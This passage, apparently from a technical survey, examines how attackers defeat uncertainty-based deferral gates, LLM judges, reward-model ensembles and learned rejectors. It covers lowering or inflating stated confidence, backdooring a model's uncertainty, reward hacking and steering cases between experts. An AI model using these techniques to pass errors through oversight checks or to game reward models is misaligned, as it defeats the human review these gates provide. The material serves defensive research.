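Comparing the wording of the answers would count "in 1932" and "it opened in 1932" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, and a second model usually makes that judgement. In the form given by *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the score is

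SE = −Σ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ)

where p(Cₖ) is the probability of group k. If the provider hides the token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace it.

Suppose a system asks ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, which is correct, three mean 1923 and one means 1930. The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 defers. If all ten answers had different wording, the entropy over wordings would be 2.30 nats, even if they all meant the same year. An attacker who gets nine of the ten answers to mean 1923 reduces the semantic entropy to 0.33 nats, and the gate accepts the error. An attacker could also target the grouping. If the second model wrongly treats 1932 and 1923 as the same answer, the original ten answers form groups of nine and one, and the semantic entropy is again 0.33 nats.

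The fifth method is to ask several different models the same question and compare their answers, which is the closest equivalent to a deep ensemble.

| Source of the score | What the attacker has to change | Are gradients available? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the answer | Yes, if the attacker has the model's parameters |
| Stated confidence | The number that the model writes | Not from the written number, so attackers usually search by trial and error |
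| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives the same answer | Not through the random sampling, but the underlying probabilities have gradients |
| Semantic entropy | How the answers divide into meanings, or how the second model groups them | The same, and sorting answers into groups has no useful gradient |
| Agreement among models | The answers of most or all of the models at once | Only for models whose parameters the attacker has |

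An attacker can't shift a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel, so gradients can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker still has to try them. The limit on how much the attacker may change the input also has to be redefined for text. *SECA* (2025) requires the altered prompt to stay within a fixed distance of the original in meaning and to remain coherent.

Recent models are still sensitive to such changes. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, searched for rewordings that made ten models contradict or go beyond the documents they were meant to answer from. Faithfulness to the documents fell by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. Making the answers worse is the first half of a joint attack, but the attacker must also keep the uncertainty score low.

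### Stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how easily an attacker can lower a model's stated confidence. They used 200 questions from each of three datasets. They mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and ran further tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The attacker saw only the model's written output and searched for a version of each question that had a similar meaning but lowered the model's stated confidence.

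One of the attacks substituted, swapped or removed words at random. Across the two main models, it lowered confidence on 42.5% of the questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions. On GPT-4o, it lowered confidence on 37.9% of the questions, by an average of 11.1 points. If a system defers to a person when confidence is below 80%, an underconfidence attack like this one would trigger deferral by lowering confidence from 90% to 72%.

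The same attack changed 42% of the originally correct answers, although it was not designed to cause errors. Much of this may be ordinary instability in the smaller model. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu appended random words about confidence to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The random words changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers, while words chosen by an optimised search changed 56%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6% and 7%.

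Averaging the confidence over several samples didn't prevent the attacks. On one dataset, random word changes lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence on 19% of the questions when it answered directly and on 67% when the system averaged several reasoned answers. Part of that increase could be due to chance, because an average of random samples varies between attempts and any drop counts as a success. But the average drop across all questions also grew, from 4 to about 11 points.

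The optimised words were more effective in some settings, where they lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by up to 29.5 points. They hardly affected GPT-3.5, although a variant that produced more natural text lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by up to 16.7 points. An attacker can reuse the same words on any number of questions, but needs access to the system prompt. Defences that reworded or randomly altered the prompt also changed the stated confidence on many unattacked prompts, and filters for unusual text missed most of the attacks.

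For a gate, the greater danger may be that a model's stated confidence barely changes when it makes errors. When Obadinma and Zhu used existing attacks designed only to cause wrong answers, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by 5% at most. Even removing most of a question's words changed the average confidence by less than 15%. An attacker who causes an error may therefore get it past the gate without also attacking the confidence.

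### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples often makes a language model more accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Even when a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can win the vote if the correct samples agree and the errors are scattered. An attacker can make a wrong answer win by making the errors coincide.

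*SMSR* (2026) describes a case in which a false claim can win a vote with fewer than half the samples. An attacker plants the claim in the information that a language model system has stored. The samples that use the claim repeat it in nearly the same words, while the others are varied wordings of "I don't know". Suppose three samples out of ten repeat the claim in the same words and the other seven are all worded differently. A vote that compares exact wording chooses the false claim. Grouping by meaning gives seven votes to "I don't know" and three to the claim, with a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats. Grouping by meaning stops helping once the claim dominates the samples, because semantic entropy is then low and the claim wins the vote.

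Taking more samples doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used a language model to find malicious proposals in online organisations that vote on changes to their own software. One pass caught 93.2% of them and three passes caught 97.7%, but five and seven passes caught no more. The percentages fit 41 and 43 out of 44, which would mean that the model missed one proposal even with seven passes. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limitation of semantic entropy, which detects only confabulations, the false answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

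The score can also be too low without an attack. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual estimate, based on counting samples in each group, underestimates the true semantic entropy. If a model gives one meaning 80% of the time and another 20%, the true entropy is 0.50 nats, but there is a 33% chance that five samples all have the first meaning, which makes the estimate zero. The paper proposes a correction for meanings that the samples have missed.

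Attacks on prompts often raise uncertainty along with the error rate. In *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), an attacker intercepted and altered questions before they reached the models. The attacks reduced accuracy, and one version consistently produced the highest uncertainty. Some defences rely on this pattern. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes a detector that rejects any prompt whose entropy exceeds a threshold set for each dataset.

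The pattern doesn't always hold. In *Furina* (2026), semantic entropy on several models peaked under moderate prompt rewriting and fell slightly under the strongest rewriting. This resembles the rise and fall in uncertainty as an image crosses a decision boundary. A detector that flags only high entropy could miss attacks that have passed the peak.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) attacks uncertainty estimates more directly, by instructing a language model to write prompts that make the target model unconfident when right and confident when wrong, while leaving its accuracy unchanged. The prompts target token probabilities and two measures of agreement among samples. Galil and El-Yaniv had the same goal for image classifiers, but here the language model writing the prompts needs only feedback on how well each confidence measure performs.

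An attacker may also raise uncertainty for reasons unrelated to a gate. *Chatter Attack* (2026) aims to waste computing power by keeping a reasoning model uncertain. The model normally becomes more certain as it approaches its final answer, but the attack includes a term that increases the entropy of each token, which pushes the model away from its expected response. If a gate used the same token probabilities, the attack could also cause deferrals.

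### Panels of models

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to grade answers or check their safety. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) describes attacks on such judges using text designed to manipulate their verdicts. The attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and 50.5% to 62.6% of them transferred between models.

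A panel of judges is harder to attack. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a search-based attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against three judges, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. The error ranges for five and seven judges overlap, so the benefit of the last two is uncertain. Committees with diverse architectures were the most effective defence tested.

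If the panel decides by majority, the attack's success rate is an upper limit on how often it would pass a gate that requires unanimity, because at least one judge dissents in many of the majority's errors.

Some weaknesses affect many language-model judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 sometimes accepted almost empty answers as correct. GPT-4o accepted answers containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. A panel of these models could therefore agree on the same error without an attacker tailoring an attack to each model.

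The judges' instructions can also be a shared weakness. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attacks on 12 models in which changing the prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A panel that gives every judge the same poor template may lose some of the benefit of using different models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes voting among judges as only partial protection.

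### Backdoors in the uncertainty score

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can install a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until an input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker then doesn't have to search for a new change to every input. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that raises the model's uncertainty without changing its preferred answer.

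They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. For these, the training loss included the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(U‖P) = Σ u log(u/p)

Here p is the model's probability for an answer and u is the probability the attacker chose, which was the same for every answer. Minimising the divergence spreads the model's probability evenly over the options. A second term in the loss trained the model to keep its original answer. With six options, for example, the original answer could have a probability of 0.175 and each of the others 0.165. The prediction is unchanged, but the entropy is 1.79 nats, almost the maximum.

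When the trigger was a short piece of text, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Particular sentence structures and writing styles also worked as triggers. However, one of the two measures counted any increase in entropy as a success, and the other counted any increase in the size of the set of plausible answers, so these rates don't measure how many cases would cross a gate's threshold.

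The backdoor usually carried over to new settings. The main exception was Mistral, where the backdoor's success rate fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2% on biomedical questions. Zeng, Jin and colleagues tested three defences on the same model. Further training on clean questions left the success rate at 100%, removing suspicious words reduced it to 98%, and deleting the 20% of parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

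This is an underconfidence attack, but the attacker could instead choose a target distribution that gives nearly all the probability to the model's current answer, which would lower the uncertainty on errors as well. Zeng, Jin and colleagues did not test that version, and their multiple-choice results don't show whether the method would work on free text. Fine-tuning ensemble members separately may not protect against the backdoor, because members that start from the same tampered model might all inherit it.

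### Reward-model ensembles

Ensembles can face similar pressure even without an attacker. Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it scores preferred answers higher. They then train the language model, known as the policy, to produce high-scoring answers. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, training can push the policy towards them, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

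An ensemble of K reward models gives each answer several scores, R₁ to Rₖ, and there are three common ways to combine them:

- Mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / K
- Worst case: the lowest of R₁ to Rₖ
- Variance-penalised: R̄ − λ · variance of R₁ to Rₖ, where λ sets the size of the penalty

The following example uses invented scores and sets λ to 0.5.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
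|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 5.0, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The mean score ranks the second answer above the good one, while the worst-case and variance-penalised scores correctly rank it lower. All three methods rank the last answer above the good one because the reward models all make the same error. A policy under enough optimisation pressure may find such answers.

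Coste and colleagues compared the three objectives in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and checked whether its score kept rising as the ensemble's score rose. They optimised the ensemble's score in two ways, by choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large batch (best-of-n) and by training the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

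Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimisation under the worst-case or variance-penalised objective, even with 25% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. Optimising the ensemble's mean reward did lead to overoptimisation with those noisy labels. With PPO, the worst-case and variance-penalised objectives reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. The results held across the reward-model and dataset sizes they tried.

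*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) concludes that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that ensembles can slow reward hacking but not prevent it. It also credits Eisenstein and colleagues with showing that disagreement between reward models effectively detects out-of-distribution answers.

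Ensembles don't necessarily need separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three full reward models with one network that had three output layers, and found similar results when a larger gold model scored the policy. The shared network takes less computation, but its outputs depend on the same internal features, which may make shared errors more likely. The similar performance might mean that separately trained reward models also share many of their errors.

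### Training reward models on adversarial answers

Bukharin and colleagues first tested whether disagreement identifies bad answers. They trained two reward models with different random seeds and measured how the gap between their scores correlated with the score from a gold model. The correlation was −0.05 on answers from an ordinary policy, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality there. It was −0.70 on answers designed to make the two models disagree. Penalizing disagreement may therefore help in extreme cases but add noise to comparisons of ordinary answers.

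They then used disagreement to find failures. They trained an attacking policy to maximise

R₁ − λR₂, while keeping R₁ above a threshold

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is another reward model. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the attack put much more weight on finding answers that the second model disliked. They kept only answers with unusually high disagreement.

The attack succeeded, meaning that the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and human reviewers preferred the ordinary one, in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, the Llama model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. Small edits to existing answers were much less effective. Replacing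 words with synonyms succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time, as judged by the same reviewers.

The attacks transferred weakly from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. The low transfer is partly a result of the search design, which targets answers that a second reward model scores low, so it is only limited evidence in favor of ensembles. A disagreement gate would flag these answers, but it would pass bad answers that all the reward models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find those.

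Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the training data as examples of what to reject, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In the test with a gold model, the method did at least as well as using the mean of an ensemble or penalising its disagreement. The process took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Adding many more adversarial answers made the results worse, probably because the answers were too similar.

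Later work found the same benefit for another weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that retrained reward models accepted close to 0% of the near-empty answers that had misled other judges. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the extra training data labelled cut-off openings of answers as incorrect. The result applies to a weakness the designers already knew about, and a policy trained against these models might find another.

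### How far the comparison with input attacks holds

Reward hacking and attacks on a disagreement gate both succeed when the models agree on an error, and stronger pressure makes both more likely to succeed. Galil and El-Yaniv's ensembles lost most of their advantage as the perturbation budget grew, and reward-model ensembles that resisted reward hacking under best-of-n sampling still needed an extra penalty under PPO.

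An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, but a policy has no such perturbation budget and can write an entirely different answer. The nearest equivalent is the penalty for moving away from the original policy, which limits the average change in the policy's behaviour but not the change in any single answer. This may be why the word-level edits Bukharin and colleagues used were such a poor guide to their reward models' weaknesses.

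Ordinary reward hacking also has no human attacker. It can occur even if the policy has no information that an ensemble exists. PPO doesn't need the reward models' gradients, only their scores, which it receives throughout training. By contrast, an attacker at a deployed gate may get few queries and has to find a successful change for each case, or one that works on many. Once training has reinforced a flaw, the policy can repeat it on new questions without further search.

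The developer controls the policy and can stop training, ask people to examine its answers, or replace the reward models before anyone uses the result. The operator of a deployed gate may not have these options. But disagreement during this kind of training usually only lowers a score and doesn't send the answer to a person, so a developer who wants human review has to add it.

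## Attacks on learned deferral rules and routers

A threshold on an uncertainty score accounts for the model's uncertainty but not for the skill of the person who receives the case. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about a scan, and the specialist is right about such scans only 60% of the time. A gate that defers whenever confidence is below 80% sends this scan to the specialist and makes an error more likely. Learning to defer replaces the threshold with a trained function, usually called the rejector, which scores the model and each expert and assigns the case to the highest scorer. An attacker can compute gradients through the rejector as through any other network. If there are several experts, the attacker can also try to choose which of them gets the case.

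### The loss behind learned deferral

The attacks in this area build on a loss from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If the system keeps a case, it pays 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the system defers, it pays 1 when the expert is wrong, plus a consultation cost c for the expert's time. The loss is the average over all cases:

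L = E[ 1(model wrong) · 1(keep) + (1(expert wrong) + c) · 1(defer) ]

The best rule is to defer when the expert's probability of being right, minus the penalty c for deferring, is at least as high as the model's. Suppose the model has a 0.80 probability of being right and the expert 0.90. Keeping the case then has an expected loss of 0.20. If c is 0.05, deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, so the system defers. If c is 0.15, that loss rises to 0.25, so the system keeps the case. A threshold gate is the special case in which every deferral has the same loss, whatever the expert answers.

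A rejector can't learn from this loss directly, because the decision to keep or defer changes abruptly and gives no useful gradient. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add one output for deferral to the classifier's usual outputs, one per class. They convert all the scores into shares s that add up to one, and (leaving out the consultation cost) minimise

−log s(correct class) − 1(expert right) · log s(defer)

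If the expert is right with probability q, then with enough data and a flexible enough network, a class with probability p gets a share of p/(1 + q) and deferral gets q/(1 + q). In the example, the model's best class gets 0.42 and deferral gets 0.47, so the attacker has to close a gap of only 0.05. Swapping two almost equally good options does little harm on average, but an attacker can pick the cases where the expert is right and the model is wrong.

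In one-stage training, the classifier and the deferral rule (the rejector) learn together. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the advantage with a linear classifier and two groups of data, the larger of which the expert handles perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and is likely to separate neither. If it is trained jointly with the rejector, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. In two-stage training, the model and the experts are already fixed and only the rejector learns, which suits an operator who doesn't want to retrain an existing model.

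### Steering cases between fixed experts

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the rejector. They assumed that changing the input doesn't change the answers of the model and the experts. That is reasonable for a person, who can't see the change, but less so for a neural network.

Montreuil and colleagues' targeted attack sends a case to a chosen option t, which may be an expert or the model. The attacker looks for the change to the input, within the budget, that minimises −log s(t), where s(t) is now the share that the rejector gives to t. The paper's formula multiplies this by a cost, but the cost doesn't depend on the change to the input, so the attacker can ignore it and doesn't need the correct label. The paper suggests that a specialist who earns a fee per case might collude with the attacker. Steering a case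 to the model instead has the effect of an overconfidence attack, because no expert sees the case.

The untargeted attack tries to send the case to any option that will get it wrong. It maximises

Σ wⱼ · (−log sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the model and all the experts, and wⱼ is the total cost of all the options except j. If the model and expert 2 are wrong and expert 1 is right, and consultation is free, expert 1 gets a weight of 2 and the others get 1 each. The attacker needs to know the correct label and what each expert would answer.

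The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and a small network that classified 61.0% of the images correctly. The three simulated experts were each right 94% of the time on their own classes and guessed on the rest. Expert 1 had 58 classes, expert 2 had 47 and expert 3 had 5. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system with a standard rejector and with SARD, the defence that Montreuil and colleagues propose.

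| Attack | Standard rejector | SARD | Accuracy of the chosen option alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% | |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% | |
| Towards the model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Towards expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

With the standard rejector, the system's accuracy under three of the targeted attacks is almost exactly that of the targeted option alone, so these attacks must have redirected nearly every image. The attack towards expert 3 redirected slightly fewer. It sent about 90% of images to expert 3, assuming accuracy on the rest stayed normal.

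The untargeted attack did less damage than sending everything to expert 3, although it is supposed to find the most harmful outcome. Its objective may be part of the reason. Suppose only expert 1 is right, and the rejector gives the model, expert 1 and expert 2 shares of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The attacker's objective is then 5.05. Moving to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 raises it to 6.20, even though the case is now more firmly assigned to the right expert. Moving to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which almost changes the decision, lowers it to 4.70. Following the gradient to raise the objective from such a starting point therefore moves the attack away from causing an error. A stronger test would run the targeted attack on each option and keep any result that causes an error.

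SARD, short for smooth adversarial regularized deferral, adds a penalty to the rejector's training. In the CIFAR-100 setting, the loss for option j becomes

−log sⱼ(x) + ν · max ‖Dⱼ(x′) − Dⱼ(x)‖

where Dⱼ lists the differences between option j's score and every other option's score, and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within the budget. The penalty is large if a small change to the image can move these differences a long way. As in ordinary training, each option's loss is multiplied by its weight wⱼ. Montreuil and colleagues set ν to 0.01 and estimated the maximum with 40 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 8/255.

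SARD makes it much harder for an attacker to choose who gets a case, but it improves accuracy less when there is no attack. It adds 6.0 percentage points to the model's own accuracy, while the standard rejector adds 11.8. Under the untargeted attack, SARD's accuracy is 49.8%, below the 61.0% that the operator would get by switching deferral off and using the model for every case. This comparison favours the model, because the attack in this experiment could not change its predictions.

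In training, the attack took 40 steps, each one fortieth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. If the test attacks used the same settings, they probably left part of the budget unused, which would make the test weaker than the budget suggests.

A second experiment tested object detection on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, with one expert network trained on animals and another on vehicles. Performance was measured by mean average precision (higher is better). The standard system scored 44.4 without an attack, 9.7 under the untargeted attack, and 17.4 and 20.4 when the attacker chose which expert received the images. The last two scores are again close to the experts' own, 17.2 and 20.0. SARD scored 43.9 without an attack and between 39.0 and 39.7 with one. The main model alone scored 39.5, so SARD kept the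 attacker from pushing the score much below that level, but the attacks still removed nearly all the benefit of having experts.

In a third experiment, on California house prices, the attacker had less control over the standard rejector. The average error rose from 0.17 to 0.40 when the attacker steered cases towards the expert on southern California, whose error across the whole state was 1.23. With SARD, the error stayed at 0.17 or 0.18 under every attack.

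### Attacking the prediction and the deferral together

When one network produces both the class scores and the expert scores, a single change to the input can affect both. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an untargeted attack can make the classifier choose a wrong class, prevent deferral to a reliable expert, or force deferral when the classifier was already right. The attacker maximises the same kind of loss that the system minimises in training. A targeted attack raises the score of one chosen class or expert.

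This design makes the joint attack easier in one respect, because the wrong class only has to score higher than every other class and every expert, whereas a threshold gate also requires the prediction to be confident. Suppose class A has a share of 0.35, class B 0.25 and the expert 0.40, so the system defers. If an attacker changes the shares to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.35, the system outputs B. A gate with a conventional confidence threshold would have deferred, because B's share is only 0.36. The attacks on entropy and variance have to push the input deep into the wrong class's region, which isn't necessary here.

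Montreuil and colleagues tested this on two image tasks, CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST (pictures of skin lesions in seven classes), with a budget of 8/255. They also used two tasks with numerical predictions, one on crime rates in American communities and one on insurance customers. They drew the target for each targeted attack at random from the possible outcomes. The figures are accuracy for the image tasks (higher is better) and root mean squared error for the numerical tasks (lower is better).

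| Task | Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Skin lesions | Standard | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| Skin lesions | Robust | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Crime rates | Standard | 10.0 | 18.1 | 56.7 |
| Crime rates | Robust | 12.1 | 12.1 | 19.7 |
| Insurance | Standard | 7.0 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
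| Insurance | Robust | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The targeted attacks on the standard image systems worked almost every time. On CIFAR-10, the system could predict one of ten classes or defer to one of three experts, who were right 36% to 39% of the time. If the attacker picked evenly among these 13 outcomes and always succeeded, the system's accuracy would be about 16%. The measured accuracy was 19.8%. For skin lesions, the same calculation gives 23%, and the measured accuracy was 27.1%.

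Attacks with random targets harmed the standard image systems more than the untargeted attack did, so the untargeted attack was again not the worst case. The untargeted attack has the same flaw as the two-stage version. For instance, when the expert and the classifier are both right, making the system more certain of the correct class raises the part of the loss that rewards deferral.

The robust version again penalises large shifts in the differences between scores. On unaltered inputs, it lowered accuracy by under 2 points on skin lesions and by 7 points on CIFAR-10, and raised the error on crime rates by about a fifth. Under targeted attack, it reduced the crime-rate error from 56.7 to 19.7, a relative reduction of about 65%. Montreuil and colleagues give this improvement as nearly 37%, which is the difference in points.

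The one-stage defence is expensive, because training has to run a separate attack for every outcome. With n training examples, A possible outcomes and T attack steps, one pass through the data takes

n · (1 + A · T)

forward and backward passes through the network. With the 13 outcomes of the CIFAR-10 system and, say, ten attack steps, that is 131 times as much as ordinary training. A two-stage rejector choosing between a model and three experts has only four outcomes, however many classes there are.

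Montreuil and colleagues did not compare their loss with ordinary adversarial training adapted to the extra outputs, which they considered beyond the paper's scope. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from their loss and how much simply from training on attacked inputs.

Both sets of attacks used simulated experts, which were either networks trained on part of the data or simple rules that answered correctly with a fixed probability. Mozannar and Sontag used human labels from a version of CIFAR-10 in some of their experiments, but they studied learning to defer without an attacker. The attack results show that an attacker can control where a case goes, but not how a human specialist would treat a case that had no obvious reason to arrive, or whether anyone would notice that one colleague was suddenly receiving all the work.

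### What the guarantees cover

Both papers prove that their losses are consistent, meaning that a system that gets close to the minimum of the training loss also gets close to the lowest achievable value of the loss under attack. In the two-stage case, suppose that the model is within e₀ of the best possible model and the rejector is within e₁ of the minimum of its training loss. The deferral loss under attack is then within

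e₀ + 0.69 · e₁

of the best possible value, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. This form of the bound assumes that the model and the rejector can represent any function. For more limited networks, further terms appear that may not vanish.

If a task leaves an attacker a lot of room, even the best possible value may be poor, and the guarantee can hold for a system that makes many errors. It also doesn't rule out a change within the budget that alters where a particular image is sent.

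The proof of consistency applies to a version of the loss that is hard to optimise, so the experiments used a smoother loss that is always at least as large. For SARD, the bound compares the smoother loss with the minimum of the harder one. If the smoother loss can't reach that minimum, the bound never reaches zero, even with perfect training. The one-stage paper more cautiously calls its smoother loss a practical stand-in. In both cases, projected gradient descent only estimates the worst change to the input, so training may miss a stronger attack.

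The loss under attack in the one-stage paper also overstates the harm a real attack can do, because it adds up the costs of all the outcomes that an attacker could reach with separate changes. If different changes to an image could lead to the correct class, with a cost of 0, a wrong class, with a cost of 1, or a poor expert, with a cost of 1.05, the loss would be 2.05, although a single altered image can cost at most 1.05. Minimising this sum doesn't necessarily minimise the cost of the worst single outcome.

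### A selector attached to the classifier

SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) learns when to decline but does not model the expert. Its three outputs share an underlying network. One predicts the class, one (the selector) decides whether to accept that prediction, and the third is used only in training. A designer might hope that a separate selector output would be harder to manipulate than the class probabilities.

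In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv used ACE, their attack that reverses the confidence ranking without changing any predicted label, against two SelectiveNets trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the selector directly, then attacked the ordinary class probability while the selector still decided what to accept. The table gives selective risk at a fixed coverage of 64.8% for the ResNet18 version and 77.8% for the VGG16 version. The last column gives the selective risk if the selector accepted all of the network's errors.

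| Network | Budget | Selector attacked | Class probability attacked | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 0.12% | 0.12% | 7.98% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0005 | 0.59% | 0.56% | 7.98% |
| ResNet18 | 0.005 | 7.47% | 7.96% | 7.98% |
| VGG16 | None | 0.67% | 0.67% | 8.30% |
| VGG16 | 0.0005 | 1.63% | 1.63% | 8.30% |
| VGG16 | 0.005 | 7.72% | 8.29% | 8.30% |

At the largest budget, a little over one brightness level, the indirect attack made the selector accept nearly every error. ResNet18 was wrong on 5.17% of all images, so its users would have had a lower error rate among accepted images without the selector.

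The indirect result suggests that the selector had learned to measure much the same thing as the class probability. Both depend on the same internal features, so an attack that moves an image away from the decision boundary also makes the selector more likely to accept it. As with dropout, the attacker then doesn't need to know how the selector works. But the indirect attack's advantage is small and appears only at the largest budget. It may also result from ACE taking only one gradient step, since an attack with more steps might make better use of the selector's own gradient. The attacker in these tests knew the network's parameters and the correct labels.

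A selector in an entirely separate network would share fewer features with the classifier. The two-stage rejectors for CIFAR-100 were separate networks, yet direct attacks on them redirected nearly every case. Montreuil and colleagues did not test whether attacks on the classifier would also affect the rejector, so their results don't show whether separation at least forces an attacker to know about the rejector.

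### Gates trained on an ensemble's outputs

A gate can also learn from an ensemble's outputs instead of from the image. In *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an ensemble of three or five members was wrong about a medical scan. They trained it on labelled validation images and set its threshold according to targets for accuracy, rejection rate and calibration. Across twelve X-ray, CT and MRI datasets, they report that it reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble.

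Some of the datasets were very small. For one set of head CT scans, the percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images. With five members, the standard ensemble rejected five images and the learned gate rejected two. Each accepted two wrong predictions.

Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe the gate's two inputs as the ensemble's confidence and its disagreement, and the abstract equates disagreement with variance. According to their formulas, the inputs are the highest probability in the averaged prediction and the entropy of that same prediction. Neither depends on how the members differ, so the gate receives the same inputs whether the members agree or disagree, as long as their average is the same. With only two classes, the highest probability determines the entropy, so the second input adds no information.

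Nguyen Hong and colleagues don report testing their gate under attack. They acknowledge that it depends on the quality of its validation data and that a shift in the data can harm it. An attacked image is such a shift. On ordinary scans, a confident prediction with low entropy is nearly always correct, so a gate trained on them is likely to accept the result of a stabilizing attack. Adding attacked scans to the gate's training might help against those particular attacks, but similar training didn't protect Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector from an adaptive attack.

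Robot controllers use disagreement in a similar way. In *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert's actions. During training, the ensemble controls the robot only if its average action is close to the expert's and the variance between members is low. Otherwise the expert acts. The method checks variance because the ensemble may match the expert by luck in an unfamiliar state.

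Their experiments, on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, tested safety during learning and did not include an attacker. The comparison with the expert's action would make an attack harder, since members that agreed on a bad action would still fail it. But the expert must supply an action at every step. A robot deployed without the expert could check only the variance, and an attacker who could alter its camera image could try to make the members agree, as with image classifiers. The robot also acts on a sequence of images, so one accepted error can lead it into states that the training data didn't cover, where the members may start to disagree again. It would depend on the task whether they did so soon enough for a person to take over.

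### Routers between language models

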